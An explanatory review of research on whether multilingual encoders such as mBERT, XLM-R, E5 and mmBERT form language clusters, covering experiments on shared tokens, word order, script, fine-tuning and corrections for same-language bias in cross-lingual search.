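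They trained a very small BERT, with 64 numbers per vector and no next-sentence task, on an easy-to-read New Testament in English and Fake-English. To measure how well it matched the two languages, they averaged its accuracy at finding the counterparts of single words and whole sentences, using both the embeddings and layer 8. It scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.00 for an untrained model. Matching words with the same meaning therefore doesn't require shared tokens.

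The two languages stayed separate, however. A plot caption in an early version of Dufter and Schütze's *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* describes the languages' token embeddings as separated but similar in structure. Almost every token's nearest neighbour was its counterpart in the other language, so the offset between the languages was small compared with the distances between words.

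English and Fake-English differ only in their token IDs, so their separation can't come from grammar, topic or ancestry. The likely cause is the training task, which rewards predicting Fake-English tokens in Fake-English sentences. If so, the model's "language identity" is just which half of the vocabulary the missing token belongs to. A language cluster in mBERT could encode something equally simple. However, the plot shows embeddings rather than final-layer vectors, and comes from only one training run of a tiny model.

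Karthikeyan and colleagues used their own Fake-English, mentioned earlier, at a larger scale. This is the XNLI accuracy of their two-language models in the second language:

| Second language | With real English | With Fake-English | Words shuffled | Only word frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% | 36.3% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% | 34.4% |

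Removing all shared tokens lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Also shuffling the words of both languages heavily during pretraining lowered it by a further 8 to 17 points. Replacing the second language's sentences with random words drawn at their usual frequencies reduced accuracy nearly to the 33% expected from guessing.

Pires and colleagues had found a similar result in mBERT. When they trained it to recognise names in one language and tested it in another, it scored between 40% and 70% even for pairs of languages with almost no tokens in common. The English BERT scored close to zero when the two languages used different scripts. But the evidence is mixed, and *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023), a review, lists both studies that found a benefit from shared vocabulary and studies that did not.

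All these scores measure transfer, not language identity. Two further experiments by Karthikeyan and colleagues are more informative about language identity. In one, they gave each language its own separator token as a label. XNLI accuracy changed by 1.3 points in Spanish, 0 in Hindi and −0.4 in Russian. This would be expected if the models already inferred the language from the words, because the label would add no information.

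In the other test, the two sentences of an XNLI item were in different languages. Accuracy was 45.7% when the first sentence was in Fake-English and the second in Hindi, compared with 79.3% when both were in Fake-English and 59.6% when both were in Hindi. If the model represented a sentence and its translation identically, accuracy on the mixed pairs should have been about as high as on the others. It was lower than on either, so the differences between the languages interfered with the model's comparison of the two sentences. The team suggests that the model may decide by matching words in one sentence to words in the other.

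### Word order

Dufter and Schütze also changed one feature of their small model or its training data at a time:

| Change | Matching score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.70 |
| separate mask token and other special tokens for each language | 0.66 |
| separate position and segment embeddings for each language | 0.30 |
| different halves of the New Testament for each language | 0.25 |
| Fake-English in reverse word order | 0.01 |

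Reversing every Fake-English sentence almost eliminated the matching, even though the model still predicted masked words about as well as before. The researchers suspect that the position embeddings are responsible. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of the reversed one, whose position depends on sentence length.

Real languages never differ this much, but a larger experiment with English, German and Hindi showed the same tendency. Reversing the German training text lowered XNLI accuracy in German from 57% to 41% and left accuracy in Hindi nearly unchanged. Differences in word order can therefore keep a model from aligning two languages, and may explain some of the distance between, say, English and Japanese in mBERT.

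None of this proves that a model uses word order to identify a language, since it can already identify Fake-English by its tokens, which differ from those of English. To test that, one could train a model on English and reversed English, using the same tokens for both. Only word order would then distinguish the two languages, so any clusters would have to come from it. Neither team reports such an experiment.

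### Topics and function words

Differences in topic can separate two language means even if a model doesn't encode language at all. Suppose 40% of the sentences in one language's Wikipedia describe villages, compared with 10% in another's, and the average village sentence is 10 units from the average of all other sentences. The two means are then (0.4 − 0.1) × 10 = 3 units apart. Chang and colleagues warn that their language axes, which come from web text, probably encode such differences too.

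Language clusters persist in translated texts, which cover the same topics in each language. Martins and Dunn used translated parliamentary sentences to control for topic, and still found three clear language clusters in the generative model they tested. Gonen and colleagues prompted mBERT to translate words from a single list of concepts, and the mask representations clustered by target language. English and Fake-English were separated even though their training texts had the same content.

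So topics aren't necessary for language clusters, but they may still strengthen the clusters in Wikipedia text. In Dufter and Schütze's experiment, giving the two languages different halves of the New Testament lowered the matching score from 0.70 to 0.25. Part of that drop may come from poorer training, since each language had half as much text and the model became worse at predicting words.

One could measure the effect on Wikipedia by selecting articles with the same mix of topics in every language and recomputing the clusters. *Crosslingual Topic Modeling with WikiPDA* (2020) offers a suitable tool. It represents each article by its links to other articles, converts the links to language-independent concepts in the Wikidata database, and finds topics among those concepts.

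Libovický and colleagues favour function words as the cue to language, but the evidence is indirect. For example, mBERT predicted French function words after a small shift of its representations towards the French mean. But Rama and colleagues found a language-family pattern in single words with no surrounding text, so that pattern can't depend on function words in the context.

A direct test would remove the function words from each sentence before mBERT processes it, then check how well a classifier still identifies the language. Leaving out their vectors afterwards is not enough, because the vectors of the other words already contain information from the function words.

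### The same language in another script

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) is the largest recent test of script, and it uses generative models. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues studied two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for "language-associated units", parts of the network that are active mostly for one language. A unit could be a single neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, few of them active at once.

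For each unit, they estimated how often it was active in each language, scaled these rates to add up to one and computed the entropy. A low entropy means that the activity is concentrated in a few languages. They then converted text from other scripts into Latin letters, selected the units again and compared the two sets with the Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of units in both sets) / (number of units in either set)

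The similarity between the original and the romanised text was typically below 0.3. The romanised text did not share units with English either, with a similarity near zero. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the units less, and the similarity was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai.

Verma and colleagues call the sets for the two scripts "near-disjoint", which is a slight overstatement. If two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.3 means that they share 46% of their units, and 0.7 means 82%. The minority of units shared between the scripts also seems to matter, because it carried the most information about the languages' families, grammar and sounds.

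The two changes also differ in severity, since romanising a text replaces nearly all its tokens and shuffling keeps them all. The results show that the units depend more on which tokens are present than on their order, but they don't separate the effect of script from that of vocabulary. Unfamiliarity with romanised text is probably not the whole explanation, since the larger models could translate it reasonably well.

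Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, reached a more favourable conclusion about meaning by using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The study compared the sparse features active at the last token of each sentence in five Gemma 3 models:

| Pair of sentences | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| same Serbian sentence in both scripts | 0.58 |
| paraphrases in the same language and script | 0.54 |
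| Serbian paraphrases in different scripts | 0.47 |
| unrelated sentences in the same language and script | 0.28 |
| unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. This is compatible with Verma and colleagues' result, because they selected only units that respond to particular languages, whereas Karne counted all active features, including those for meaning. Serbian is also a favourable case for finding a small effect of script, because the models were probably trained on plenty of it in both scripts.

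The lower half of the table is the most relevant to language identity. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts shared about as many features as unrelated sentences in the same script, and more than Serbian and English sentences did. So something about Serbian seems not to depend on its letters. However, the same-script average includes English, and the study used only 30 sets of sentences.

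### Transliteration in mBERT and XLM-R

Both studies used generative models, so a separate test is needed to find out whether mBERT's language clusters depend on script in the same way. The existing transliteration experiments on mBERT and XLM-R measure task performance rather than clustering.

*When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (2020) adapted mBERT to languages missing from its training data. Converting Uyghur from Arabic to Latin letters raised its scores by 16 points in parsing and 20 in recognising names. The paper attributes the gain to mBERT being able to connect Uyghur with Turkish, a related language written in Latin script. The same conversion hurt performance on Mingrelian, because mBERT could no longer connect it with its relative Georgian, which was in the training data in Georgian script. Romanising Arabic and Russian, which mBERT already covers, did not automatically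 bring a similar gain.

This is compatible with the Fake-English results, where shared tokens hardly mattered. Those models saw large amounts of both languages during training and could align them through their structure. mBERT had never trained on Uyghur, so tokens shared with Turkish were probably its main way of connecting the two.

*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) reports that transliterating the input made the base XLM-R model's answers more consistent across languages. It concludes that the model doesn't sufficiently align words with their transliterations. Models with extra training on matching words across languages did about equally well with or without transliteration. These results agree with the findings on Llama and Gemma, but they too measure answers, not language identity.

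Serbian would suit a direct test on mBERT because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Researchers could train a language classifier on mBERT's vectors for Cyrillic Serbian and a range of other languages, then test it on the same Serbian sentences in Latin letters. They would have to leave Croatian and Bosnian out of the training languages, because both are almost identical to Serbian in Latin script. If the classifier still chose Serbian, that would mean mBERT encodes something about the language beyond its script. If it chose Slovenian or Polish, it would more likely be relying on the tokens.

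Another option is to compare models that differ only in the script of their training text. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) trained such encoders from scratch on six languages, using either the original or romanised text. Romanising barely reduced performance for languages with alphabets and similar scripts, but it harmed performance for Chinese and Japanese. Running the cluster and classifier tests on both versions would show how much of the language signal remains when every language uses the same letters.

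## Do the language clusters survive fine-tuning, and do newer encoders have them?

Most of the results so far describe mBERT and XLM-R as released. People usually fine-tune such models before using them, which means training them further on a particular task, and this changes the vectors. Many newer encoders also get extra training that gives translations similar vectors. Either kind of training could weaken the language clusters.

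### Fine-tuning mBERT on English tasks

Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues studied fine-tuning in *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning* (2021). They fine-tuned mBERT on English examples of two tasks and tested it in other languages. One was part-of-speech tagging, where the model labels each token as a noun, a verb and so on, with tests in 33 languages. The other was inference, with XNLI as the test. (The paper counts 15 languages for XNLI, but one of them, Swahili, is not among its 33, and the sample sizes fit 14.)

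To track the language, the team froze mBERT before and after fine-tuning and trained a single-layer classifier to name one of the 33 languages from the final-layer vectors. It always learned from Wikipedia text. For tagging it classified single tokens, and for inference whole texts. These are the macro F1 scores:

| | Tagging, before | Tagging, after | Inference, before | Inference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
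| The task itself | 51.2% | 59.6% | 29.7% | 66.3% |
| Language, on the task's test data | 78.3% | 0.3% | 49.8% | 39.2% |
| Language, on Wikipedia | 59.3% | 0.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |

Fine-tuning on natural language inference weakened the language clusters. On XNLI, the V-measure for language fell from 35.1% to 6.8%, where random clusters would score about 1.5%. The V-measure for the three possible answers rose from 0.1% to 20.3%. The vectors now clustered more by answer than by language, even in languages that the fine-tuning had not included.

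The fine-tuned model still encoded the input's language, however. On Wikipedia, the classifier identified it as well after fine-tuning as before. The classifier's ten-point drop on XNLI is harder to interpret, because it was trained on encyclopedia paragraphs and already did badly on XNLI's sentence pairs before fine-tuning. Macro F1 may also exaggerate its errors. If the classifier labels a few sentences as Dutch, which is not an XNLI language, common software includes Dutch in the average with a score of zero.

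### Did tagging erase the language?

The fall from 78.3% to 0.3% after tagging looks far more dramatic. Tanti and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning devotes mBERT's limited capacity to the task at the expense of language. But 0.3% is suspiciously low. Random guessing among 33 languages would give a macro F1 of about 3%. To score much less, a classifier has to give nearly the same answer every time. If it always names one of 33 equally common languages, its F1 is

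F1 for that language = 2 × (1/33) × 1 / (1/33 + 1) = 0.059

macro F1 = 0.059 / 33 = 0.0018, or about 0.2%

With unequal languages, a score of 0.3% is what a classifier would get by always naming a language with about 5% of the tokens.

A properly trained classifier would also give a constant answer if the vectors held no information about the language, because naming the most common language every time would then be the best strategy. But there are two signs that the training went wrong. The team reused the training settings that worked best for tagging for the language classifier. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, was also 0.001 before fine-tuning but 0.1 afterwards. Corrections that large can easily keep a classifier from settling on a good solution.

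The other sign is the language F1 of 0.1% on Wikipedia for a version of the tagging model that the team trained to hide the language. The most common of the 33 languages must have at least 1/33 of the tokens, so a classifier that always chose it would score at least 0.18%. The team's classifier therefore hadn't learned which language was most common. Its learning rate was 0.001, so a high learning rate can't be the whole explanation. On the tagging data, the same model's vectors had a V-measure of 12.5% for language, compared with about 3% for random clusters (assuming 33 clusters).

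These two results are hard to reconcile unless the classifier failed, because K-means is itself a linear rule. It assigns a vector x to the nearest centre c, which is the centre with the largest value of

c · x − ‖c‖² / 2

A single-layer linear classifier can reproduce K-means cluster assignments exactly. So if K-means groups the languages better than chance, some linear classifier can also identify them better than chance.

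mBERT might have lost language information because it saw only English during fine-tuning. Tanti and colleagues think this unlikely, because it wouldn't explain why the classifier did so much worse after tagging than after inference. But that difference may not be real if the classifier failed to train properly after tagging. Retraining it with several learning rates would settle this. The t-SNE plots don't depend on the classifier, and they show the languages mixing after both tasks. So it is fairly safe to say that tagging weakened the clusters, but not that it erased the language information.

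### Forcing the model to confuse languages

The team also tried to remove the language on purpose while fine-tuning. One method was gradient reversal, which Libovický and colleagues had used in continued pretraining. The other, entropy maximisation, alternates between two phases. First the language classifier trains alone. Then mBERT trains on the task while also trying to make the classifier's probabilities y(l) for the languages as equal as possible:

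loss = (1 − w) × task loss + w × (−Σ ln y(l))

With two languages, the sum in the second part is 1.39 when the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5, and 2.41 when it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Training therefore pushes the vectors towards a state in which the classifier gives both languages the same probability.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gradient reversal | Entropy maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
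| Tagging, macro F1 | 59.6% | 53.5% | 56.8% |
| Inference, macro F1 | 66.3% | 62.2% | 62.1% |
| Language F1 on Wikipedia, inference model | 97.2% | 1.5% | 54.3% |
| Language V-measure on XNLI, inference model | 6.8% | 18.8% | 20.0% |

Neither method improved either task, and the paper's definitions suggest a possible reason. Vectors are *language-neutral* if translations get nearly the same vector, but a model achieves *language confusion* once the language can't be identified from its vectors. Even a useless model that gave every text the same vector would achieve perfect language confusion.

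The lower task scores don't prove that confusion is harmful, though. In all four of these runs, a search over 20 random combinations of settings picked a learning rate for mBERT itself that was 10 to 100 times lower than in ordinary fine-tuning. mBERT may therefore have changed less, which would explain both the lower scores and why its language clusters on XNLI stayed clearer than after ordinary fine-tuning.

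### Training on translations

None of this fine-tuning used translations. Encoders for multilingual search are often trained on them, since a query's vector should be close to that of a relevant document in any language. mGTE, an encoder for multilingual search, is a masked language model fine-tuned on labelled data within and across languages.

Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, compared mGTE with that original model. They took 1,000 English sentences and their Japanese translations, averaged the token vectors of each sentence and drew t-SNE plots for four of the twelve layers:

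| Layer | Before fine-tuning | mGTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | separate | separate |
| 4 | separate | separate |
| 8 | separate | less separate |
| 12 | separate | completely mixed |

mGTE also found translations more accurately in its higher layers. This is good evidence that fine-tuning caused the mixing, because the comparison follows one model through its training. It covers only two languages, however, and every sentence in the plots has a translation there too. A sentence and its translation can be nearest neighbours even if a small language offset remains.

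The same paper reports such an offset in mGTE's last layer. Wada and colleagues averaged each word's last-layer vectors from 100 sentences, and the resulting word vectors formed clear English and Japanese clusters. When they built compact vectors from the principal components but left out the seven strongest, the two languages mixed. Leaving them out also raised the average F1 for finding translated sentences from 33.2% to 74.6% for English and Japanese, and from 39.2% to 88.6% for English and Chinese. So mGTE's last layer still contains language information, although the plot of whole sentences doesn't show it.

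XLM-R gets much better at cross-lingual search after training on a modest number of translations. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* tested it on mMARCO, searching documents in 14 languages for each query. XLM-R ranked the right document in the top hundred for 1.6% of queries, hardly better than the 1.3% expected by chance. After training on up to 1,000 translated sentences per language pair, this rose to 68.0%. The test measures only search quality, so it can't show how much of the gain came from weaker language clusters.

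*M3DR* (2025) plots how language clusters changed while a document-search model based on Gemma 3, a generative model, was being trained. After 500 training steps, six languages formed separate clusters on the first two principal components. After about 5,000 steps, the clusters had almost completely mixed. The languages could still differ along components the plots don't show.

### Multilingual E5 still separates languages

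Alignment training doesn't always remove the clusters. Kim and colleagues plotted 1,000 texts per language with multilingual-e5-large, a popular search encoder, and the languages formed separate regions with little overlap. E5 and mGTE had different training data, and the two teams plotted different texts, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from the models. Plotting the same sentences with both models would show this.

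Further evidence comes from online shopping, where some recommendation systems turn each product's vector into a short series of codes. The first code is the best match from a learned list, and each later code describes what the previous ones left out. The system follows these codes like branches of a tree, so if a translated listing has a different first code, the system takes a branch that leads away from the product.

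Bohra and Bohra (2026), in *Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?*, tested this with 20,000 English Amazon listings and their machine translations. They used E5 vectors, three codes per product and 256 options for each code. This is how often a version of a listing kept the first code of the English original:

| Text used to learn the codes | English rewording | Spanish translation | Japanese translation |
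|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 90.1% | 67.6% | 64.3% |
| 80% English, 10% Spanish, 10% Japanese | 89.0% | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| equal thirds | – | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The contrast between 89.0% and 7.7% comes from the second row, and the first row shows how much it depends on the codes. With English-only codes, all the codes describe differences between English listings, yet a Japanese translation still gets the right one almost two thirds of the time, so its vector must share a good deal of meaning with the English one. Once the training text includes Japanese, some codes probably move into the Japanese region, as K-means centres would, and the two versions of a product then get different codes because of their language.

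The rewordings are also a very mild comparison, since they only reorder sentences and replace a few words with synonyms. They move the vector by a cosine distance of 0.011, against 0.113 for the Japanese translations. To separate the effect of language from that of distance, Bohra and Bohra moved each English vector just as far toward another product. All three codes then stayed the same in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the Japanese translations. Translation therefore changes the codes because it moves the vector far, and the direction seems to matter little. But both figures are so close to zero that the test could miss a small difference.

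Bohra and Bohra repeated some of these measurements with LaBSE, which also learned from translations. A linear classifier could tell the three languages apart 99.9% of the time with E5 and 84.6% with LaBSE, where guessing would give 33.3%. LaBSE also places translations closer together relative to the distance between two random listings. A Japanese translation is 24% as far from its original as a random listing in LaBSE, and 46% as far in E5. E5 packs all its vectors into a narrow range of directions, so two random listings are 0.246 apart in E5 and 0.679 apart in LaBSE. The paper notes that LaBSE doesn't place translations closer together in absolute terms, since its English–Japanese distance is 0.165.

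### Same-language documents crowd the search results

Language clusters do the most harm when a search covers several languages at once, as in LAReQA. Suppose that, based on meaning alone, a relevant English document has a similarity of 0.5 to a Chinese query and an irrelevant Chinese document has 0.2. If sharing the query's language adds 0.4, the irrelevant document scores 0.6 and ranks above the relevant one. If the collection has enough Chinese documents, they can fill the first page of results.

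*SHIFT* measures this preference on Belebele, a set of passages translated into many languages. It searched passages in 14 languages, so each query had 14 correct results, one per language. Its main score, nDCG@20, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct results rank nearer the top of the first 20. It also counted how many correct results in languages other than the query's made the top 20. This is useful because a system can do well on ordinary measures just by finding documents in the query's language.

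SHIFT is also a method for correcting the preference. For each language, it averages the difference between a translated passage and the original in the query's language, over 533,000 pairs. It then subtracts some or all of this average from every document in that language and leaves the queries alone. These are the results for Chinese queries:

| Model | nDCG@20, original | nDCG@20, corrected | Other languages found, original | Other languages found, corrected |
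|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.321 | 0.825 | 19.5% | 80.2% |
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 0.597 | 0.661 | 57.2% | 65.4% |
| bge-m3 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 0.875 | 0.884 | 86.7% | 87.8% |

The preference depends on the model. It makes E5 perform very poorly on Chinese queries but hardly affects bge-m3, another encoder. It also depends on the query's language, since E5 scores 0.816 on English queries before the correction. The correction brings E5 level with bge-m3, so E5 had already encoded the meaning well enough, and most of its problem was a fairly constant language offset.

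The best share of the average to subtract was 60% for E5 and 100% for the other models. The study chose these shares using the same benchmarks it reports, which inflates the results slightly, but every share it tested improved the average score. Subtracting more from a single language retrieved more documents in that language and eventually displaced relevant ones in the others.

Reordering the first results with a second model, a reranker, doesn't necessarily remove the preference. *All Languages Matter* (2026) finds that rerankers favour English and the language of the query. With BGE-Reranker, about 60% of the documents were in one of these two languages. How strong a bias that is depends on how many relevant documents the collection had in each language.

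### How LANGSAE editing works

Kim and colleagues developed a different correction for E5, called LANGSAE editing. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which converts each vector's 1,024 numbers into 262,144 units, keeps at most the 4,096 strongest, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the vector as a combination of the units it kept.

The next step is to find the units linked to language. The team ran labelled texts through the autoencoder and recorded how often each unit was active in each language. A unit counts as frequent in a language if it is active in at least 99.9% of its texts. Here are three invented units:

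| Unit | Chinese texts | Japanese texts | English texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.95% | 62% | 3% | frequent only in Chinese |
| B | 99.96% | 99.92% | 5% | frequent in several languages |
| C | 12% | 11% | 14% | not linked to language |

To edit a Chinese vector, the method sets units such as A and B to zero and rebuilds the vector from the rest. It does the same for queries and documents in every language, using each language's own list. The main experiments also remove every unit that is frequent in at least two languages, even if it is not frequent in the language of the text.

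A unit that is active in nearly every Chinese text moves those texts' vectors in the same direction. Removing it is therefore close to subtracting a language offset, as SHIFT does, except that the amount subtracted can vary from text to text.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on Belebele in ten languages and on XQuAD, a similar dataset, in six. Recall@20 is the share of correct results that reach the top 20. The scores are averages over the query languages:

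| Vectors | Belebele nDCG@20 | Belebele recall@20 | XQuAD nDCG@20 | XQuAD recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original E5 | 0.536 | 0.496 | 0.714 | 0.781 |
| strongest principal components removed | 0.539 | 0.503 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| rebuilt with no units removed | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.720 | 0.787 |
| rebuilt without the language units | 0.653 | 0.628 | 0.861 | 0.915 |

Rebuilding the vectors without removing any units hardly changed the scores, so the gain comes from removing units. As a control, removing the same number of other units that are nearly always active would test more directly whether the gain depends on language.

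For Chinese queries on Belebele, nDCG@20 rose from 0.340 to 0.695 after editing. The share of irrelevant results in the top 20 that were in Chinese fell from almost all to 40%. That is still four times the 10% expected if the ten languages were equally represented, so the edit reduces the preference for Chinese results without removing it.

Kim and colleagues say that the gains are largest for languages with distinctive scripts, but the pattern is uneven. On Belebele, Arabic and Japanese queries gained about 0.20, while Hindi gained 0.06 and Russian only 0.003. Portuguese, which uses the Latin alphabet, gained 0.12. On XQuAD, however, Russian improved from 0.797 to 0.896.

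SHIFT's simpler subtraction reached 0.825 for Chinese queries on Belebele, starting from a similar score. The two studies used different sets of languages, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the autoencoder may be more complex than necessary. However, LANGSAE needs only a language label for each text, not translations. It also works on stored vectors and takes about a twentieth of the time needed to encode the text again.

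Both benchmarks have a correct answer in every language, so any language preference lowers the score. Real collections may have the answer in only one language. Some users may also want results in their own language, and Kim and colleagues warn that editing can bring up documents the searcher can't read.

### What about mmBERT?

mmBERT, which Marone and colleagues released in 2025, is the closest modern successor to mBERT and XLM-R. Like them, it learned to predict masked tokens without training on translated sentence pairs. Its training began with 60 languages, grew to 110 and reached 1,833 only in the last 100 billion of about 3 trillion tokens. The base model averages 77.1% on XNLI, compared with 74.6% for the base XLM-R.

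Nobody seems to have published a language-identity test of mmBERT. Marone and colleagues evaluate it on classification, question answering and search, and none of these tasks measures language clusters or how well a classifier can identify the language.

Existing search results can't show whether newer encoders such as mmBERT have language clusters. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* tested mmBERT without any training for search. The model ranked the right document in the top hundred for 6.0%, 12.1% and 30.3% of queries on three datasets, better than XLM-R but far below E5's 48.3%, 77.5% and 93.8%. Language clusters could be part of the reason for mmBERT's low scores. But on the third dataset, where all the queries are in English, translating every document into English raised its score only from 30.3% to 34.9%, so most of its failures there have little to do with the language of the documents.

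mmBERT probably has language clusters. Like mBERT, it has to predict whether a masked word is *lait* or *milk*, and mGTE's original masked language model kept English and Japanese apart in all four plotted layers. But mmBERT's vectors may cluster more or less strongly than mBERT's, and in different layers.

mmBERT also offers an experiment that mBERT doesn't. More than 1,700 of its languages, including Faroese, appeared only at the end of training, after it had already learned related languages such as Icelandic. The team has released checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different stages. Researchers could therefore test whether Faroese vectors start out among the Icelandic ones and form a cluster of their own once the model trains on Faroese.
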